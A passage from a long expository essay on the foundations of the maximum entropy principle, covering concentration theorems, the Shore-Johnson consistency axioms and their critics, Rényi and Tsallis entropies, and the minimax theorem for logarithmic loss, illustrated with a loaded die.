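| 10 | 0.047, 0.077, 0.119, 0.176, 0.247, 0.334 |
| Limit for long runs | 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240, 0.347 |

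When ten tosses of a die must total 45, high scores become more probable because they leave more possibilities for the other tosses. A first toss of 6 leaves 39 for the other nine, which can happen in 277,464 ways, while a first toss of 1 leaves 44, which can happen in only 39,303. The statistician Cosma Shalizi traces the same reasoning in physics back to Boltzmann in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006, revised 2025). When a small part of a large body of matter can exchange energy with the rest, the probability of each state of the small part is proportional to the number of states it leaves open to the rest. This gives the exponential formula of statistical mechanics.

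Grünwald (2008), in *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game*, proved stronger versions of both theorems. One covers any property of the whole sequence, not only the proportions of the faces. Its proof starts from independent tosses of a die that follows the maximum entropy distribution. Each face is x ≈ 1.449 times as probable as the one below it, so the probability of a sequence depends only on its length and total. Given a total of 4,500 in 1,000 tosses, all sequences are therefore equally probable, both for this die and for a fair one.

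The loaded die has a total of exactly 4,500 with a probability of about 1/120. So if a property has probability ε for the loaded die, at most a proportion 120ε of the sequences with this total have it. The factor of 120 grows only as the square root of N, or as N^(k/2) with k constraints. Any property whose probability for the loaded die falls exponentially with N therefore becomes exponentially rare among the sequences with the right average. Jaynes's concentration result is a special case, as are statements about order, such as how often a 5 follows a 4.

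Grünwald's other theorem is that, given the average of all N tosses, the first m jointly behave in the limit like independent tosses of the maximum entropy die, as long as m/N goes to zero. For example, m can be N/log N. The theorem can't hold for all N tosses, because the average and the first N − 1 tosses determine the last one. Van Campenhout and Cover had also treated several draws at once, but without an explicit bound on how fast the number of draws can grow. Grünwald also applied these results to repeated coding.

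### Constraints that arrive later

In a passage Grünwald quotes, Jaynes requires the information used in the concentration argument to include "all the constraints actually operating in the random experiment". Grünwald shows how much this condition matters with the example of someone who knows that a die has a mean score of 4.5 and adopts the maximum entropy distribution. The person then learns that the die lands on 4 half the time and on 5 half the time. This agrees with the mean of 4.5, but for 1,000 tosses it leaves only about one in 10³⁹⁹ of the sequences counted using the mean alone.

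Under the new constraint, the maximum entropy distribution becomes half 4s and half 5s, and the concentration theorem applies again to the sequences that remain. Nearly all of these look like tosses of a fair coin, with a 5 following a 4 about half the time. But the earlier majority of sequences was no evidence against a die of this kind, because it was a majority only among the sequences that the reasoner had not yet excluded. Counting sequences can't show whether an important constraint is missing.

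Jaynes already took a failed prediction as a sign of an unstated constraint, and he could use the 95% range to judge how large a mismatch should count. He tried this on the recorded tosses of Rudolf Wolf's dice.

### Equally likely sequences

The counting argument gives every sequence the same weight. That suits a fair die and independent tosses, where each sequence of N tosses has probability 1/6ᴺ. But the probability that 1,000 tosses of a fair die average exactly 4.5 is only about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁰. Anyone who saw such an average would conclude that the die was loaded, so it is strange to keep using weights that suit a fair one.

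One alternative is to treat the die's six probabilities as unknown, with all possible sets of them equally likely beforehand. Every histogram, rather than every sequence, then has the same probability. If the average of 1,000 rolls was 4.5, a record of 500 4s and 500 5s is exactly as probable as the histogram closest to maximum entropy. The proportions do not concentrate around any one distribution, however long the record. Their expected values are the equally weighted average of all the distributions with a mean of 4.5, the same alternative that Shannon's uniqueness theorem could not exclude.

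The Wallis derivation involves the same choice of what to count. The units of probability are imaginary and identical, so swapping two of them leaves the proposed distribution unchanged. Counting arrangements of units favours the maximum entropy distribution, while counting each distribution once favours none. Counting arrangements seems natural in the story of the blindfolded helper, but only because the units are assumed to land independently.

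A follower of Jaynes can reply that the equal weights express a lack of information, not a belief that the die is fair. This would explain why a reasoner might use them without having tested the die. It doesn't explain why the equal weights should go to sequences rather than to histograms or possible loadings of the die, and the conclusion depends on that choice.

The equal weights have a better foundation in statistical mechanics, where they come from Boltzmann's postulate, a physical hypothesis that the probability of an observable state of matter is proportional to the volume of microscopic states compatible with it. Shalizi accepts maximum entropy there as an approximation, a "short-cut for exact probability calculations under special circumstances", but rejects it as a general rule of inference. He adds that a physicist can measure only a few bulk quantities, while a statistician usually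 has every observation. A statistician with the full record of 1,000 tosses would have no reason to use only the average, and maximising entropy with all six observed proportions as constraints returns those same proportions.

### From the record to the next toss

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objects that a property of long runs does not justify a judgement about the next toss. Even if nearly all long sequences of tosses that average 4.5 contain about 35% sixes, one needs a further premise to conclude that the next toss has a 0.35 probability of being a six.

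The conditional limit theorem can supply this premise only for a toss in the run whose average the reasoner knows. In the usual story of the loaded die, someone reports the average of N past tosses and asks about the next one. Assuming that all sequences of N + 1 tosses are equally likely beforehand leads to the maximum entropy distribution for a toss within the run of N. But it also makes the tosses independent, so each face has a probability of 1/6 on the next toss, whatever the past average was.

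One solution is to read the constraint as the average of a long run that includes the next toss. The theorem then applies, but a report about past tosses doesn't give that average. Another is to treat the past tosses as evidence about how the die is loaded, as most people would. The sequences are then no longer equally likely, and the answer depends on which loadings the reasoner thought probable beforehand. There is a wider dispute about whether conditioning on long sequences can justify the maximum entropy rule for a Bayesian.

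### Other ways of counting

The step from counting to Shannon's entropy also depends on the multinomial coefficient, which is the right count only if every sequence of outcomes is a separate possibility. Korbel reviews systems that don't meet this condition. For each one, he takes the logarithm of the number of possible arrangements and obtains a different entropy.

The oldest examples come from quantum physics. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states. If the particles are distinguishable, there are four arrangements, and in two of them the particles are in different states. Bosons, such as photons, are indistinguishable, so exchanging them does not produce a new arrangement. There are then three arrangements, and the particles are in different states in only one. Electrons are fermions, which cannot share a state, so only that one arrangement is possible. For many particles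 with a given average energy, the three ways of counting give different distributions over the energy levels. The distributions agree when there are far more states than particles, because particles then rarely share a state.

The count is different for particles that can bind together. Suppose 10,000 particles can stay single or form pairs, with one possible state for each form and no difference in energy. Korbel's formula puts about 99% of them in pairs, because there are so many ways to choose partners.

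In some processes, the current outcome restricts which outcomes can come next. One example is a ball on a staircase that always jumps to a randomly chosen lower step and, on reaching the bottom, starts again from a step chosen at random. Korbel shows that the ball visits step i with a frequency proportional to 1/i. For six steps, the frequencies from the bottom up are 0.408, 0.204, 0.136, 0.102, 0.082 and 0.068. Someone who knew only the number of steps and maximised Shannon's entropy would assign 1/6 to each.

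These examples do not rule out maximising Shannon's entropy over complete arrangements. Physicists often derive the distributions for bosons and fermions this way, assigning probabilities to states of the whole gas rather than of a single particle. The staircase example likewise needs probabilities for whole paths of the ball. To apply the principle correctly, the reasoner must know which arrangements are possible, and the six outcomes and their average do not determine this.

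## Arguments from consistency axioms

Shannon's conditions concern how to measure uncertainty, and the counting argument depends on which possibilities one chooses to count. In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson argued more directly, listing conditions that any consistent rule of inference should satisfy and claiming to prove that only one rule satisfies them all. That rule minimises relative entropy from a given starting distribution, which is the same as maximising entropy when that distribution is uniform.

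### Shore and Johnson's axioms

Somazzi and Garlaschelli (2023), in *Learn your entropy from informative data*, restate the four axioms roughly as follows.

- Uniqueness: the information must lead to a single distribution.
- Invariance: a change of coordinates, such as from the length of a cube's side to its volume, must not change the answer.
- System independence: if two systems are independent, it must not matter whether the reasoner treats the information about each one separately or puts both into one joint distribution.
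- Subset independence: if the information concerns separate groups of outcomes, it must not matter whether the reasoner treats each group alone or all the outcomes together.

Shore and Johnson also assumed, without listing it as an axiom, that a reasoner who learns nothing keeps the starting distribution.

Subset independence is the least familiar of the four axioms. Suppose someone learns that the low scores of a die (1, 2 and 3) average 2.2. The axiom requires the relative probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 to depend on that average and not on anything the person learns about how probability is divided among 4, 5 and 6. The total probability of the low scores can still change.

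### From the axioms to relative entropy

The argument is easiest to follow in a version that Caticha (2021), in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, credits to John Skilling. A reasoner ranks all the candidate distributions and chooses the top one. If the ranking is transitive, the reasoner can represent it by giving each distribution a number, and then choose the distribution that maximises that number. The axioms restrict the formula for the number.

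Subset independence makes the formula a sum with one term for each outcome. If two candidates differ only in how they divide probability among the low scores, the choice between them can't depend on the probabilities of the high scores, and a sum of separate terms has this property. Invariance then restricts the terms. For a continuous quantity, the probability per unit of length changes when we change the variable, but the ratio of the candidate p to the starting distribution q does not. The rule must therefore minimise an expression of the form

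Σ q(x) Φ(p(x)/q(x))

for some function Φ.

System independence determines Φ. If the constraint is the average of a function f, the method of Lagrange multipliers gives Φ′(p/q) = α + λf at the solution. For two systems with a constraint on each, the joint solution satisfies

Φ′(p/q) = α + λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂,

where f₁ depends only on the first system and f₂ only on the second. If the starting distribution makes the systems independent, the axiom requires the joint solution to be the product of the two separate solutions, so the ratio p/q is also a product, r₁r₂. Thus Φ′ has to turn a product into a sum. The only smooth functions that do this for every r₁ and r₂ are multiples of the logarithm, plus a constant. The expression to minimise is then Σ p log(p/q), apart from constants that do not affect the choice.

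### An unrequested correlation

Two events each have probability 0.7, and nothing is known about how they are related. The probability that both occur can be anything from 0.4 to 0.7. Maximising entropy gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which treats the events as independent.

The rule that picks the straight-line distribution for the loaded die minimises the sum of squared probabilities. If t is the probability that both events occur, each event occurs alone with probability 0.7 − t and neither occurs with probability t − 0.4. The sum of squares is

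t² + 2(0.7 − t)² + (t − 0.4)²,

which is smallest at t = 0.45. The events are now negatively correlated. On learning that one event has occurred, the reasoner lowers the probability of the other from 0.7 to 0.64, and on learning that it has not, raises it to 0.83. Nothing in the information supports this. If each event has probability 0.9, the rule goes further and gives probability 0 to the case in which neither occurs, so the reasoner becomes certain that at least one of them will.

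A worse consequence of the sum-of-squares rule is that its estimate for one die can change when another die is added to the problem. For a single die with an expected score of 4.5, the rule gives a probability of 0.024 to a 1 and 0.310 to a 6. If the reasoner adds a second die, also with an expected score of 4.5, and minimises the sum of squares over all 36 pairs of scores, the first die's probabilities rise to 0.040 for a 1 and 0.322 for a 6. The rule also gives zero probability to every pair that totals less than 5. A person using it would have to decide which other dice to include before estimating one. Maximising entropy gives the same answer for the first die with or without the second.

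### Principles of common sense

In work published in 1990, Jeffrey Paris and Alena Vencovská reached the same rule by studying uncertain reasoning. They imagined an agent that knows only a finite set of constraints on probabilities, and asked how it should choose one probability distribution that satisfies them. They collected principles that seemed to be common sense and found, to their surprise, that only maximum entropy satisfied them all.

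Their principles include some that few people would dispute. Renaming the possibilities must not change the answer, nor must learning something the answer already implied. For example, if the maximum entropy distribution for the die gives 6 a probability of 0.347, a report that this probability lies between 0.3 and 0.4 should make no difference. A principle of open-mindedness allows an outcome to have probability zero only if the constraints force it to. The sum-of-squares rule violates this principle in the example with two events of probability 0.9. Another principle, independence, requires two events to be independent given a third if the evidence links them only through that third event.

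Paris (1998), in *Common sense and maximum entropy*, later reduced the list to a single principle, roughly that similar problems should have similar solutions. He described the result's setting as a "rather narrow context". The agent has finitely many possibilities to consider and knows nothing except the constraints. The theorem does not cover a person who also has a vague sense that the two events might be connected, unless that person can express that sense as a constraint.

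### Uffink's objection

Shore and Johnson stated their axiom for independent systems, but in the proof they applied it whenever the reasoner has separate information about two systems. In 1995, the philosopher of physics Jos Uffink pointed out that having separate information about two systems does not make them independent. He concluded that the uniqueness proofs were flawed or depended on unreasonably strong assumptions.

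If the reasoner knows that the systems are independent, the joint distribution must be a product, and this is a further constraint. The sum-of-squares rule then causes no trouble. For two dice with probabilities aᵢ and bⱼ, the sum of the squared joint probabilities is

Σ (aᵢbⱼ)² = (Σ aᵢ²)(Σ bⱼ²),

and it is smallest when each factor is smallest. Each die gets the same straight-line distribution as it would alone. The same factoring works for any power, so a whole family of rules meets the axiom in this weaker sense. They maximise

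U = (Σ p(x)ˢ)^(1/(1−s)),

or any increasing function of it, where s is a positive number. The logarithm of U is the Rényi entropy of order s, named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. As s approaches 1 it becomes Shannon's entropy, and s = 2 gives the sum-of-squares rule. Karbelkar (1986), in *On the axiomatic approach to the maximum entropy principle of inference*, had already found that consistency alone allows a family of this kind.

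The members of the family give different answers for the two events with probability 0.7 when the reasoner does not impose independence.

| Order s | Both occur | Only the first (same for the second) | Neither occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.504 | 0.196 | 0.104 |
| 1 (Shannon) | 0.490 | 0.210 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.410 | 0.290 | 0.010 |

Somazzi and Garlaschelli agree with Uffink that independence is itself an assumption. They argue that if no information is available about whether the systems are independent, a distribution that makes them so is not "maximally noncommittal" in Jaynes's sense. On this view, the table is not necessarily an argument for Shannon's entropy, even though only s = 1 adds no correlation.

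Assuming independence affects learning. Suppose the two events are heads on two tosses of the same bent coin, which either lands heads 40% of the time or always lands heads, with equal probability. Each toss then has a probability of 0.7 of landing heads, but the probability of two heads is 0.58, and seeing heads once makes heads more probable the next time. Someone who assumed independence would learn nothing about the second toss from the first. A defender of maximum entropy can answer that "both tosses are of the same coin" is information the reasoner should have included. This seems right, but it means that the choice of constraints and starting distribution, rather than the rule, determines much of the answer.

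Somazzi and Garlaschelli prefer to estimate s from data. They add an axiom that a uniform distribution, which contains no information, can't reveal anything about s. Among the increasing functions of U, this axiom selects the Rényi entropy, and they show that one can then estimate s by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observations most probable. Their approach gives up the search for a single rule, and it doesn't help someone who knows only that a die averages 4.5, because a single average contains almost no evidence about s.

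### Caticha's replies

The physicist Ariel Caticha has defended relative entropy in two ways. In the earlier defence, *Updating Probabilities*, Caticha and Giffin (2006) accepted the weaker axiom, which applies only to systems the reasoner knows to be independent. They confirmed that this axiom leaves a one-parameter family of rules and proved that it excludes all others.

They then argued that the parameter s can't depend on the person, because two people with the same starting distribution and the same information must reach the same conclusion. So it must be a property of the system. A joint inference about two independent systems, one on Earth and one in a distant galaxy, uses a single value of s, and it agrees with the separate inferences only if both systems have that value. Any other system on Earth is also independent of the distant one, so it must have the same value too. They concluded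 that s must be a universal constant.

Caticha and Giffin took the empirical success of statistical mechanics as strong evidence that s = 1. Jaynes had derived statistical mechanics with Shannon's entropy, and it works for essentially every system in or near thermal equilibrium.

This reply makes the case for maximum entropy partly empirical, which Jaynes had tried to avoid. The method's successes in physics are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Boltzmann's postulate about microscopic states could explain them without any general rule of inference. The argument for a universal constant also has a gap. Someone who knows that two systems are independent can analyse each with its own value of s and multiply the results, without making a joint inference. Caticha and Giffin need one formula to cover both systems because they are looking for a rule that applies to everything, and a critic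 can deny that such a rule exists.

In his 2021 paper Caticha returned to the stronger axiom but treated it as part of the design of a tool, writing that it "is not a consistency requirement". Under this axiom, if the starting distribution makes two systems independent and the new information includes no connection between them, the new distribution should keep them independent. In his view this follows from what he called the principle of minimal updating, by which people should change their beliefs only as far as new information requires. He did not claim that the systems really are independent, since any induction can fail.

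He wants such a tool because science would be impossible without it. A physicist studying one system must be able to ignore the rest of the universe unless something suggests that it matters. The example with the second die supports him, because under the sum-of-squares rule an unrelated die changes the estimate for the first. The defence is more convincing for someone who has good reason to think the systems are independent than for someone who has only started from a uniform distribution. With two yes-or-no events, a uniform starting distribution gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4, which already makes the events independent, so maximum entropy preserves an independence that nobody had evidence for.

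### Pressé and Tsallis

The same disagreement appeared in physics. In 1988 Constantino Tsallis proposed the entropy (1 − Σ pˢ)/(s − 1), which gives the same rankings as the Rényi entropy of the same order and equals 1 − Σ p² when s = 2. Physicists call it nonadditive because the entropy of two independent systems combined is not the sum of their entropies. Its supporters apply it to systems whose parts are strongly correlated.

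In 2013 Steve Pressé and three colleagues used Shore and Johnson's axioms to argue that maximising such entropies introduces biases that the data do not justify, like the correlation in the example of two events. Tsallis replied in 2015 that the axioms do not suit wide classes of complex systems. In *Reply to C. Tsallis' "Conceptual Inadequacy of the Shore and Johnson Axioms"*, Pressé and colleagues (2015) rejected his reasoning and maintained that the axioms favour the usual entropy.

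Pressé and his colleagues are right that a nonadditive entropy adds correlations. But calling these correlations errors requires accepting the strong form of system independence, which Uffink had questioned twenty years earlier. Jizba and Korbel (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, again found a one-parameter class of entropies compatible with the axioms. They argued for the wider class with examples from a pair of quantum bits and the momenta of particles produced in proton collisions.

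It is doubtful, though, that correlations should be represented in the entropy. A physicist who knows how strong they are can add them as a constraint. For example, given that two events occur together with probability 0.45, maximum entropy returns 0.45. If the physicist knows only that some correlation exists, choosing s = 2 also fixes its sign and size, and for two events that each have probability 0.7 the sign is negative. An entropy with a parameter fitted to a particular kind of system may still predict well, but it is then a model of those systems, and its success is not evidence that it is a good general rule for reasoning from averages.

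### Invariance under reformulation

In *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference*, Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries (June 2026) avoid the dispute over independent systems by starting from different requirements. They require a rule of inference to give the same answer to equivalent forms of the same problem. They add requirements in steps, and each step leaves a smaller family of rules.

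Their example is a building with three floors, which have four, three and two rooms. The task is to estimate the number of people in each room from partial information. They begin with three requirements:

- If there are 5 people on floor 1 and between 7 and 12 on the other two floors together, changing the 5 to a 7 must not affect the estimates for the other floors.
- If the information concerns only the totals for floors, the estimated totals must be the same as they would be if nobody had mentioned rooms.
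- If nothing is known about the rooms on a floor, the proportions in which its people are divided among them must not depend on how many people there are.

The last of these requirements gives the rule a reference measure, namely the proportions used when there is no information about the rooms. With some technical assumptions, the three requirements together leave the rules that minimise an f-divergence,

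Σ p(x) g(q(x)/p(x)),

where q is the reference measure and g is any strictly convex function, meaning one whose graph curves upward throughout. This is a broad family. It includes relative entropy, with g(u) = −log u, and the sum-of-squares rule, with g(u) = 1/u and a uniform q. Every rule in the family agrees with conditioning when the information is an event.

The next requirement is that when there is information about both a total and the proportions within it, changing the information about the total must not change the estimated proportions. Suppose the first room on floor 2 has twice as many people as the other two rooms together, and the floor has between 7 and 12 people. If the reasoner then learns that the floor has 14 people instead, the estimated proportions in the three rooms must stay the same. Only power functions and the logarithm satisfy this requirement, which leaves the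 α-divergences. With a uniform reference measure, these correspond to the Rényi and Tsallis entropies, the same family that Uffink reached, although this step does not use independent systems.

To narrow this to relative entropy alone, Trésor and colleagues extend the requirement from totals to weighted totals. If people pay different rents in different rooms, a floor's total rent is a weighted total. They argue that changing the total rent should not change the estimated proportions of people in the rooms.

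Relative entropy doesn't satisfy this condition as worded. Suppose two rooms each have a reference count of 10 people, each person pays 1 unit of rent in the first room and 2 in the second, and only the total rent is known. With the usual form of relative entropy for counts, a total of 30 gives 10 people in each room, but a total of 60 gives 15 in the first and 22.5 in the second. The ratio also changes under the slightly simpler form that Trésor and colleagues use. The sum-of-squares rule puts twice as many people in the second room whatever the total, so the rent example cannot be a reason to prefer relative entropy.

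The proof relies on how a rule handles several weighted totals at once. Once the reasoner has inferred a distribution from some of the totals, any further inference must be able to use that distribution as its reference measure. Trésor and colleagues note that their requirement implies transitivity, which Imre Csiszár had used in 1991 to single out relative entropy. Transitivity means that a reasoner who takes in constraints in stages, keeping the earlier ones in force, ends up with the same distribution as one who takes them in all at once.

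The difference appears in the loaded die example when someone first learns that the expected score is 4.5 and then learns that the probability of a six is 0.4, with the expected score still 4.5.

| Rule | Probabilities of faces 1 to 6 |
|---|---|
| Relative entropy, at once or in stages | 0.067, 0.087, 0.112, 0.145, 0.188, 0.400 |
| Sum of squares, at once | 0.060, 0.090, 0.120, 0.150, 0.180, 0.400 |
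| Sum of squares, in stages | 0.035, 0.102, 0.145, 0.162, 0.155, 0.400 |

In the last row, the straight-line distribution from the first stage is the reference measure for the second, and the rule minimises Σ p²/q.

A separate requirement is that swapping the names of the rooms must not matter. This forces the reference measure to be uniform, which gives the maximum entropy principle. Trésor and colleagues identify this step with the principle of insufficient reason and describe it as a commitment, not a neutral default. The step works only for a finite number of outcomes, because a general continuous space has no natural uniform measure, but the rest of their result extends to continuous quantities.

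Transitivity is hard to reject for a rule that updates beliefs, because the current distribution is supposed to contain everything learned so far. A reasoner whose conclusions depended on whether two reports arrived together or a day apart would have to explain why the delay mattered. But a reasoner can instead keep a list of all the constraints and return to the original reference measure whenever the list grows. The sum-of-squares rule then gives one answer for each list, without contradiction, because the reasoner never starts from an intermediate answer. Caticha notes that Jaynes designed maximum entropy to assign probabilities from a fixed underlying measure, not to update an arbitrary earlier distribution. Transitivity, the requirement that singles out relative entropy, is therefore least compelling for the use Jaynes originally had in mind.

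## The minimax theorem for logarithmic loss

The axioms restrict how a rule of inference may behave but leave out the loss from a bad forecast, which is where decision theory starts. Suppose that a forecaster is scored by logarithmic loss and knows only that the true distribution meets certain constraints. The maximum entropy distribution is then the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Jaynes argued informally for something similar, using the example of an engineer who designs a code from letter frequencies alone. The full result has a short proof that needs neither Shannon's conditions nor a count of sequences.

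### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player loses the other gains. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails, and Ann pays Bob 1 if the choices match and nothing if they differ. If Ann chooses first and Bob sees her choice, he copies it and she pays 1. If Bob chooses first and Ann sees his choice, she picks the opposite and pays 0.

A player who moves first should judge each option by its worst outcome. If Ann moves first, the best she can guarantee is the minimax value of the game, the smallest worst-case payment, which is 1 here. If Bob moves first, the best he can guarantee is the maximin value, the largest payment he can be sure of receiving, which is 0 here. The maximin can never exceed the minimax, because Bob can secure at least as much by moving second, even if he ignores Ann's move.

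The two values become equal if the players can choose at random. If Ann tosses a fair coin, she pays 1/2 on average whatever Bob does, and if Bob tosses one, he receives 1/2 on average whatever Ann does. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that randomising makes the two values equal in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options. The players then have a pair of strategies, called a saddle point, from which neither can gain by changing alone. Ann's coin toss is also an equalizer rule, meaning that her expected payment is the same whatever Bob does.

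### The forecasting game

The game relevant to maximum entropy has two players, a forecaster and Nature. The forecaster can choose any distribution q over the outcomes, and Nature chooses the true distribution p from those that meet the constraints. An outcome x occurs with probability p(x), and the forecaster's loss is −log q(x).

The logarithmic loss is 0.010 nats for an outcome to which the forecaster gave probability 0.99, 0.693 for one given 0.5, and 4.605 for one given 0.01. It has no upper limit, and it is infinite if an outcome given probability 0 happens. Since the loss is also a code length, one can equally imagine a sender who picks a code and whose loss grows with each digit sent.

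The mathematician Peter Doyle worried that such a game might be "rigged up to justify the maximum entropy distribution", since any point is the maximum of some function. In his privately circulated note *Why maximize entropy?*, Doyle (1982) described it as a game against God and asked why the payment should be a logarithm. Roger Rosenkrantz suggested in reply that someone who knows the true distribution should do best by naming it. The logarithm is roughly the only payment with this property.

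If there are at least three outcomes and the payment depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, then only a logarithmic payment rewards honesty. Let the payment be φ(q(x)). For q = p to minimise the expected payment Σ p(x) φ(q(x)), the method of Lagrange multipliers requires p(x) φ′(p(x)) to be the same for every outcome. This has to hold for every p, so φ′(t) must be a constant divided by t, and φ must be a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant. Some payments that also depend on the probabilities of the other outcomes reward honesty too, and they lead to different entropies.

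Now suppose that Nature moves first and the forecaster sees p. The forecaster's best reply is to name p itself, and the expected payment is the entropy H(p). Nature therefore picks the candidate with the greatest entropy, so the maximin value of the game is the maximum entropy. This interprets the maximum entropy principle but does not justify following it, because the forecaster in this version already knows the distribution. *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (2025) makes the same distinction for a betting game between a gambler and the world. If the world moves first, the game corresponds to ordinary probability theory, where the probabilities are known.

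A reasoner with partial information has to choose q first. We ask which q has the smallest worst-case expected loss, and whether this loss is larger than the maximin value.

### The proof

Grünwald and Dawid give a simple proof for the case where the constraints fix expected values. If the set of outcomes is finite and the only constraint is that a function f of the outcome has expected value F, the maximum entropy distribution is p*(x) = exp(λf(x))/Z, where Z is the partition function.

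The first step is to calculate what the forecaster pays for naming p*. Taking the logarithm gives

−log p*(x) = log Z − λf(x).

The forecast p* has loss log Z − λf(x). Every candidate p gives f the expected value F, so the expected loss of p* is log Z − λF under every candidate, which makes p* an equalizer rule. Since p* is itself a candidate, this constant equals its expected loss under p*, which is the entropy H(p*).

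The second step compares entropies. For any candidate p, the smallest possible expected loss is H(p), and naming p* can't do better than that. Therefore

H(p) ≤ log Z − λF = H(p*),

which confirms, without any calculus, that p* has the greatest entropy of all the candidates. The maximin value is H(p*).

In the last step the forecaster names some other distribution q. Nature can respond with p*, and the expected loss is then

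H(p*) + D(p*‖q).

The relative entropy D(p*‖q) is positive for every q other than p*, so the worst-case expected loss of any such q is greater than H(p*). The worst-case expected loss of p* is exactly H(p*), by the first step. Therefore p* is the unique minimax decision, and the minimax value, the maximin value and the maximum entropy are equal.

With several constraints, λf(x) becomes a sum of such terms and nothing else changes. If the constraints force some outcomes to have probability zero, one can leave those outcomes out.

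The forecaster may name a distribution that violates the constraints, but Grünwald and Dawid emphasise that the best forecast satisfies them anyway. Doyle at first required the forecaster to choose a distribution that satisfies the constraints, but dropped this requirement after talking to Rosenkrantz.

### Losses on the loaded die

For the die with an expected score of 4.5, the loss for face i is 2.912 − 0.371(i − 1). The losses for faces 1 to 6 are

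2.912, 2.541, 2.170, 1.799, 1.428, 1.057.

At a mean score of 4.5, the formula gives an expected loss of 1.614 nats, or 2.328 bits, under every distribution with that mean. A die that lands only on 4 and 5, with equal probability, has an expected loss of (1.799 + 1.428)/2 = 1.614 nats. A die that lands on 1 with probability 30% and on 6 with probability 70% has an expected loss of 0.3 × 2.912 + 0.7 × 1.057 = 1.614 nats.

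Other forecasts, except the fair-die forecast, have expected losses that depend on the die. The table gives each forecast's range of expected losses over all dice with a mean of 4.5.

| Forecast | Lowest expected loss (nats) | Highest expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Half 4s, half 5s | 0.693 | No limit |
| Straight-line distribution | 1.505 | 1.942 |
| Fair die | 1.792 | 1.792 |
| Equally weighted average of all candidates | 1.522 | 1.675 |
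| Maximum entropy | 1.614 | 1.614 |

The fair-die forecast has a loss of 1.792 nats (2.585 bits) whatever happens, so it is also an equalizer rule, which shows that equalizer rules are not always minimax. Topsøe (1979), in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, called codes of this kind "cost-stable" and used them to find the maximum entropy distribution. For the die, every forecast proportional to xⁱ has the same expected loss under every distribution with mean 4.5. This loss is log Z − 4.5 log x, where Z is the sum of the six powers. For x = 1, 1.2, 1.449 and 2, it is 1.792, 1.657, 1.614 and 1.717. The loss is smallest for the one forecast of this form that itself has a mean of 4.5. Looking for forecasts whose expected loss doesn't depend on Nature's choice thus leads to exponential families.

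The straight-line forecast has its highest loss when the die lands on 1 with probability 30% and on 6 with probability 70%, because it assigns a 1 a probability of only 0.024. This worst-case loss is 0.33 nats above that of the maximum entropy forecast, a much larger gap than the one between their entropies. But if the die lands only on 4 and 5, with equal chances, the straight-line forecast has the lower loss, at 1.505 nats, and the theorem doesn't help someone who thinks such dice are likely.

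The comparison with the equally weighted average is closer. A forecaster who considers all the candidates equally likely expects a loss of 1.611 nats per toss from naming the average and 1.614 from naming the maximum entropy distribution. The worst-case loss is 1.675 for the average and 1.614 for maximum entropy. Choosing maximum entropy therefore raises this forecaster's expected loss by about 0.003 nats per toss and lowers the worst-case loss by 0.061. This looks like a good trade, but whether to make it depends on how much weight one should give to the worst case.

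### Betting on the die

*Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (Grünwald, 2013; the paper dates from 2000) also uses a lottery to explain what logarithmic loss means for a gambler. Suppose that a ticket on any face of the die costs 1 and pays 6 if that face comes up, which are fair odds for a fair die. The gambler bets all his capital on every toss, putting a fraction q(i) on face i. If face x comes up, his capital is multiplied by 6q(x).

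To maximise expected capital after one toss, a gambler would bet everything on the most probable face. If the die follows the maximum entropy distribution, betting everything on 6 multiplies the capital by 2.08 on average, but the gambler loses everything the first time another face comes up. The chance of surviving ten tosses is about one in 39,000.

Over many tosses, the growth rate of a gambler's capital is the average of log 6q(x). By the law of large numbers, the gambler whose strategy has the higher expected logarithm almost certainly ends up richer, and the ratio between the two fortunes grows exponentially. Choosing the fractions to maximise the expected logarithm is called Kelly betting or proportional gambling. A gambler who knows the true distribution does this by dividing his capital in proportion to the true probabilities. One who knows only the constraints can maximise the worst-case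 growth rate. Since the expected growth rate is log 6 minus the expected logarithmic loss, the best choice is again the maximum entropy distribution.

For the loaded die, this gambler puts 34.7% of his capital on 6, 24.0% on 5, and so on down to 5.4% on 1. His capital grows at a rate of 1.792 − 1.614 = 0.178 nats per toss, or about 19.5%. If 100 tosses average exactly 4.5, he ends with about 55 million times his initial capital, regardless of which faces came up or in what order.

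If a gambler uses the straight-line proportions, his capital grows by 33% per toss when half the tosses land on 4 and half on 5. It shrinks by 14% per toss when 30% land on 1 and the rest on 6.

Changing the odds changes the reference measure. For the seven-sided die with the number 6 on two sides, fair odds would be 7 on each of the scores 1 to 5 and 3.5 on a 6. Growth then depends on the ratio of the gambler's fraction to the reference probability, and the best worst-case strategy minimises relative entropy from that measure. Doyle used the same kind of payment in his game, so a player who keeps the starting distribution neither wins nor loses.

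In the betting version, 0.347 is the share of capital to put on a 6, and it need not be an estimate of how often 6s occur. Grünwald thought that the maximum entropy distribution should be seen first as a strategy for this game, and that it may be "wrong yet useful" as a guess at the true distribution. The theorem gives no guarantee to someone who bets only on the next toss being a 6, at some other odds. The argument for the logarithm also assumes that the bettor reinvests over many rounds.

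### Which sets of candidates the theorem covers

The proof uses constraints that fix expected values, which make p* an equalizer rule. Topsøe proved the result more generally, for any convex set of candidates whose entropies have a finite upper limit. A set is convex if any mixture of two candidates is also a candidate. Grünwald points out that von Neumann's theorem is not enough by itself, because it lets the players use every mixture of their options, whereas here Nature is confined to a given set of distributions.

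Topsøe's argument works by mixing. Let p* be the candidate with the greatest entropy and p any other candidate, and let m = (1 − ε)p* + εp, where ε is a small positive number. The entropy of a mixture is the average entropy of its parts plus their average relative entropy from the mixture:

H(m) = (1 − ε)[H(p*) + D(p*‖m)] + ε[H(p) + D(p‖m)].

Since m is a candidate, H(m) is at most H(p*). Dropping the term D(p*‖m), which is never negative, and rearranging gives H(p) + D(p‖m) ≤ H(p*). As ε goes to zero, m approaches p*, and in the limit

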